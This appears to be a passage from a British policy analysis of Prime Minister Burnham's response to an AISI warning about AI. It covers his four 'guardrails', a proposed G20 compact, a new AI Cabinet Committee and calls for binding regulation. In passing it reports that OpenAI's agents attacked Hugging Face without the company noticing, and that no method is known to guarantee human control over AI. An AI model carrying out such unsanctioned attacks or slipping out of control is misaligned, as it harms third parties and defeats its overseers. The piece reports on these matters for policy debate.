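Burnham read out two passages from AISI's letter and called the session "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He credited Sunak with setting up AISI, and said that he did not want to alarm anybody and that AI could greatly benefit health research and productivity. He also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he became Prime Minister in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham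 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

He also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the totals, so the size of the increase is unclear, and organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI. The NCSC has separately told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

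Burnham then set out four principles, or "guardrails", that he wants other governments to accept. The table gives what seems to be the main difficulty with each.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | AISI knows of no method that guarantees this |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
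| Independent checks | Outside experts verify that developers manage the risks | AISI has no legal right of access |
| AI for good | The public benefits, and bad actors cannot get the models | Anyone can download an open-weight model |

On the third guardrail, Burnham went further in person than No 10 did in writing, suggesting that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". This would be a significant change, because AISI usually tests a model shortly before release, but companies now use their strongest models internally for months before that, including to build the next ones. As ai-monitor argues, rules that apply only when a product reaches the market come too late to cover this internal use. Embedded experts could observe it if the companies agreed to let them in.

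Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, and complained that Anthropic had blacked out much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not answer the complaint directly. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. He said some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene.

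That evening No 10 also published Burnham's two-page letter to the MPs who had questioned him, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

### The Manchester Compact and the AI Cabinet Committee

Burnham hopes to turn the four guardrails into a "Manchester Compact", an agreement that G20 leaders would sign at a summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

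The G20 has the right members, since it includes both the United States and China. But its agreements are not legally binding, and its members may want different things. Burnham credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to ABC News. Trump has also made beating China in AI a national priority, so he is unlikely to accept a rule that slows American companies down.

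The timetable is another problem, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, AI will be able to complete tasks about five times as long by then.

At home, the Prime Minister announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". He had abolished the committee on digital government and technology less than three months earlier. The new committee could settle disputes between the Taskforce, which wants departments to use AI, and officials worried about whether AI is secure. Having the Prime Minister as chair gives it more authority than most committees, but he has less time for it than another minister would. The government does not appear to have published the committee's membership or how often it will meet.

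### Responses and the case for a binding law

Byrne welcomed the four principles and said they echoed his committee's 18 November report on AI safety. But Burnham did not announce the binding rules for AI developers that many of his critics want. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Vallance, as science minister, had stood by that promise.

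In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the promise was sensible in 2024 but relied on abilities that AI did not yet have. Anthropic's Mythos model has since found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, and Ritchie thinks it is time to legislate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not meet this need, because it is mainly meant to make possible targets harder to attack and places few demands on the companies whose models might help the attackers.

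Campaigners and researchers disagree about what a law should try to achieve. On the day of the committee's report, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement in which public figures accused Anthropic of racing towards self-improving AI. Ginns and colleagues look for ways to oversee self-improvement so that people stay in control if it happens. Their approach fits more easily with Burnham's guardrails, which would let development continue under supervision. But if de Zoete and Burnikell are right that no reliable method of control exists, supervision may not be enough, and the case for slowing down becomes stronger.

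At least one of the companies, Anthropic, also says it wants legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* on 3 December that Amodei had published an essay with five things an AI law should include, and had described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Companies that expect regulation have good reason to help write it, so ministers will need advice from people who don't work for them. In the Institute for Government podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, the journalist Alex Hern considered what a Prime Minister can do to prepare for the next AI shock.

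### The Taskforce's part

The Taskforce had almost no visible part in these events. In October the Cabinet Office said the Taskforce was leading "wider work" on AI risks, but nobody from it gave evidence at the hearing the next day. No 10 did not name the Taskforce, Vallance or Narayan in its announcement of 30 November. The warning came from AISI, the cyber reviews went to Romeo and the DWP, and Burnham spoke to the companies himself.

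The Taskforce's officials may well have helped in private. Ilott used to oversee AISI, and Jade Leung has posts in both organisations. Vallance could also have advised Burnham without anyone announcing it. His absence from public view is still surprising. He spent the pandemic explaining uncertain and frightening science to a Prime Minister, and AISI's letter required much the same skill.

By early December the government had not published a new remit for the Taskforce or moved AISI into it. Safety had become the main subject of Burnham's AI policy, but the Taskforce's latest public project was still the one to help young people in Liverpool find work.
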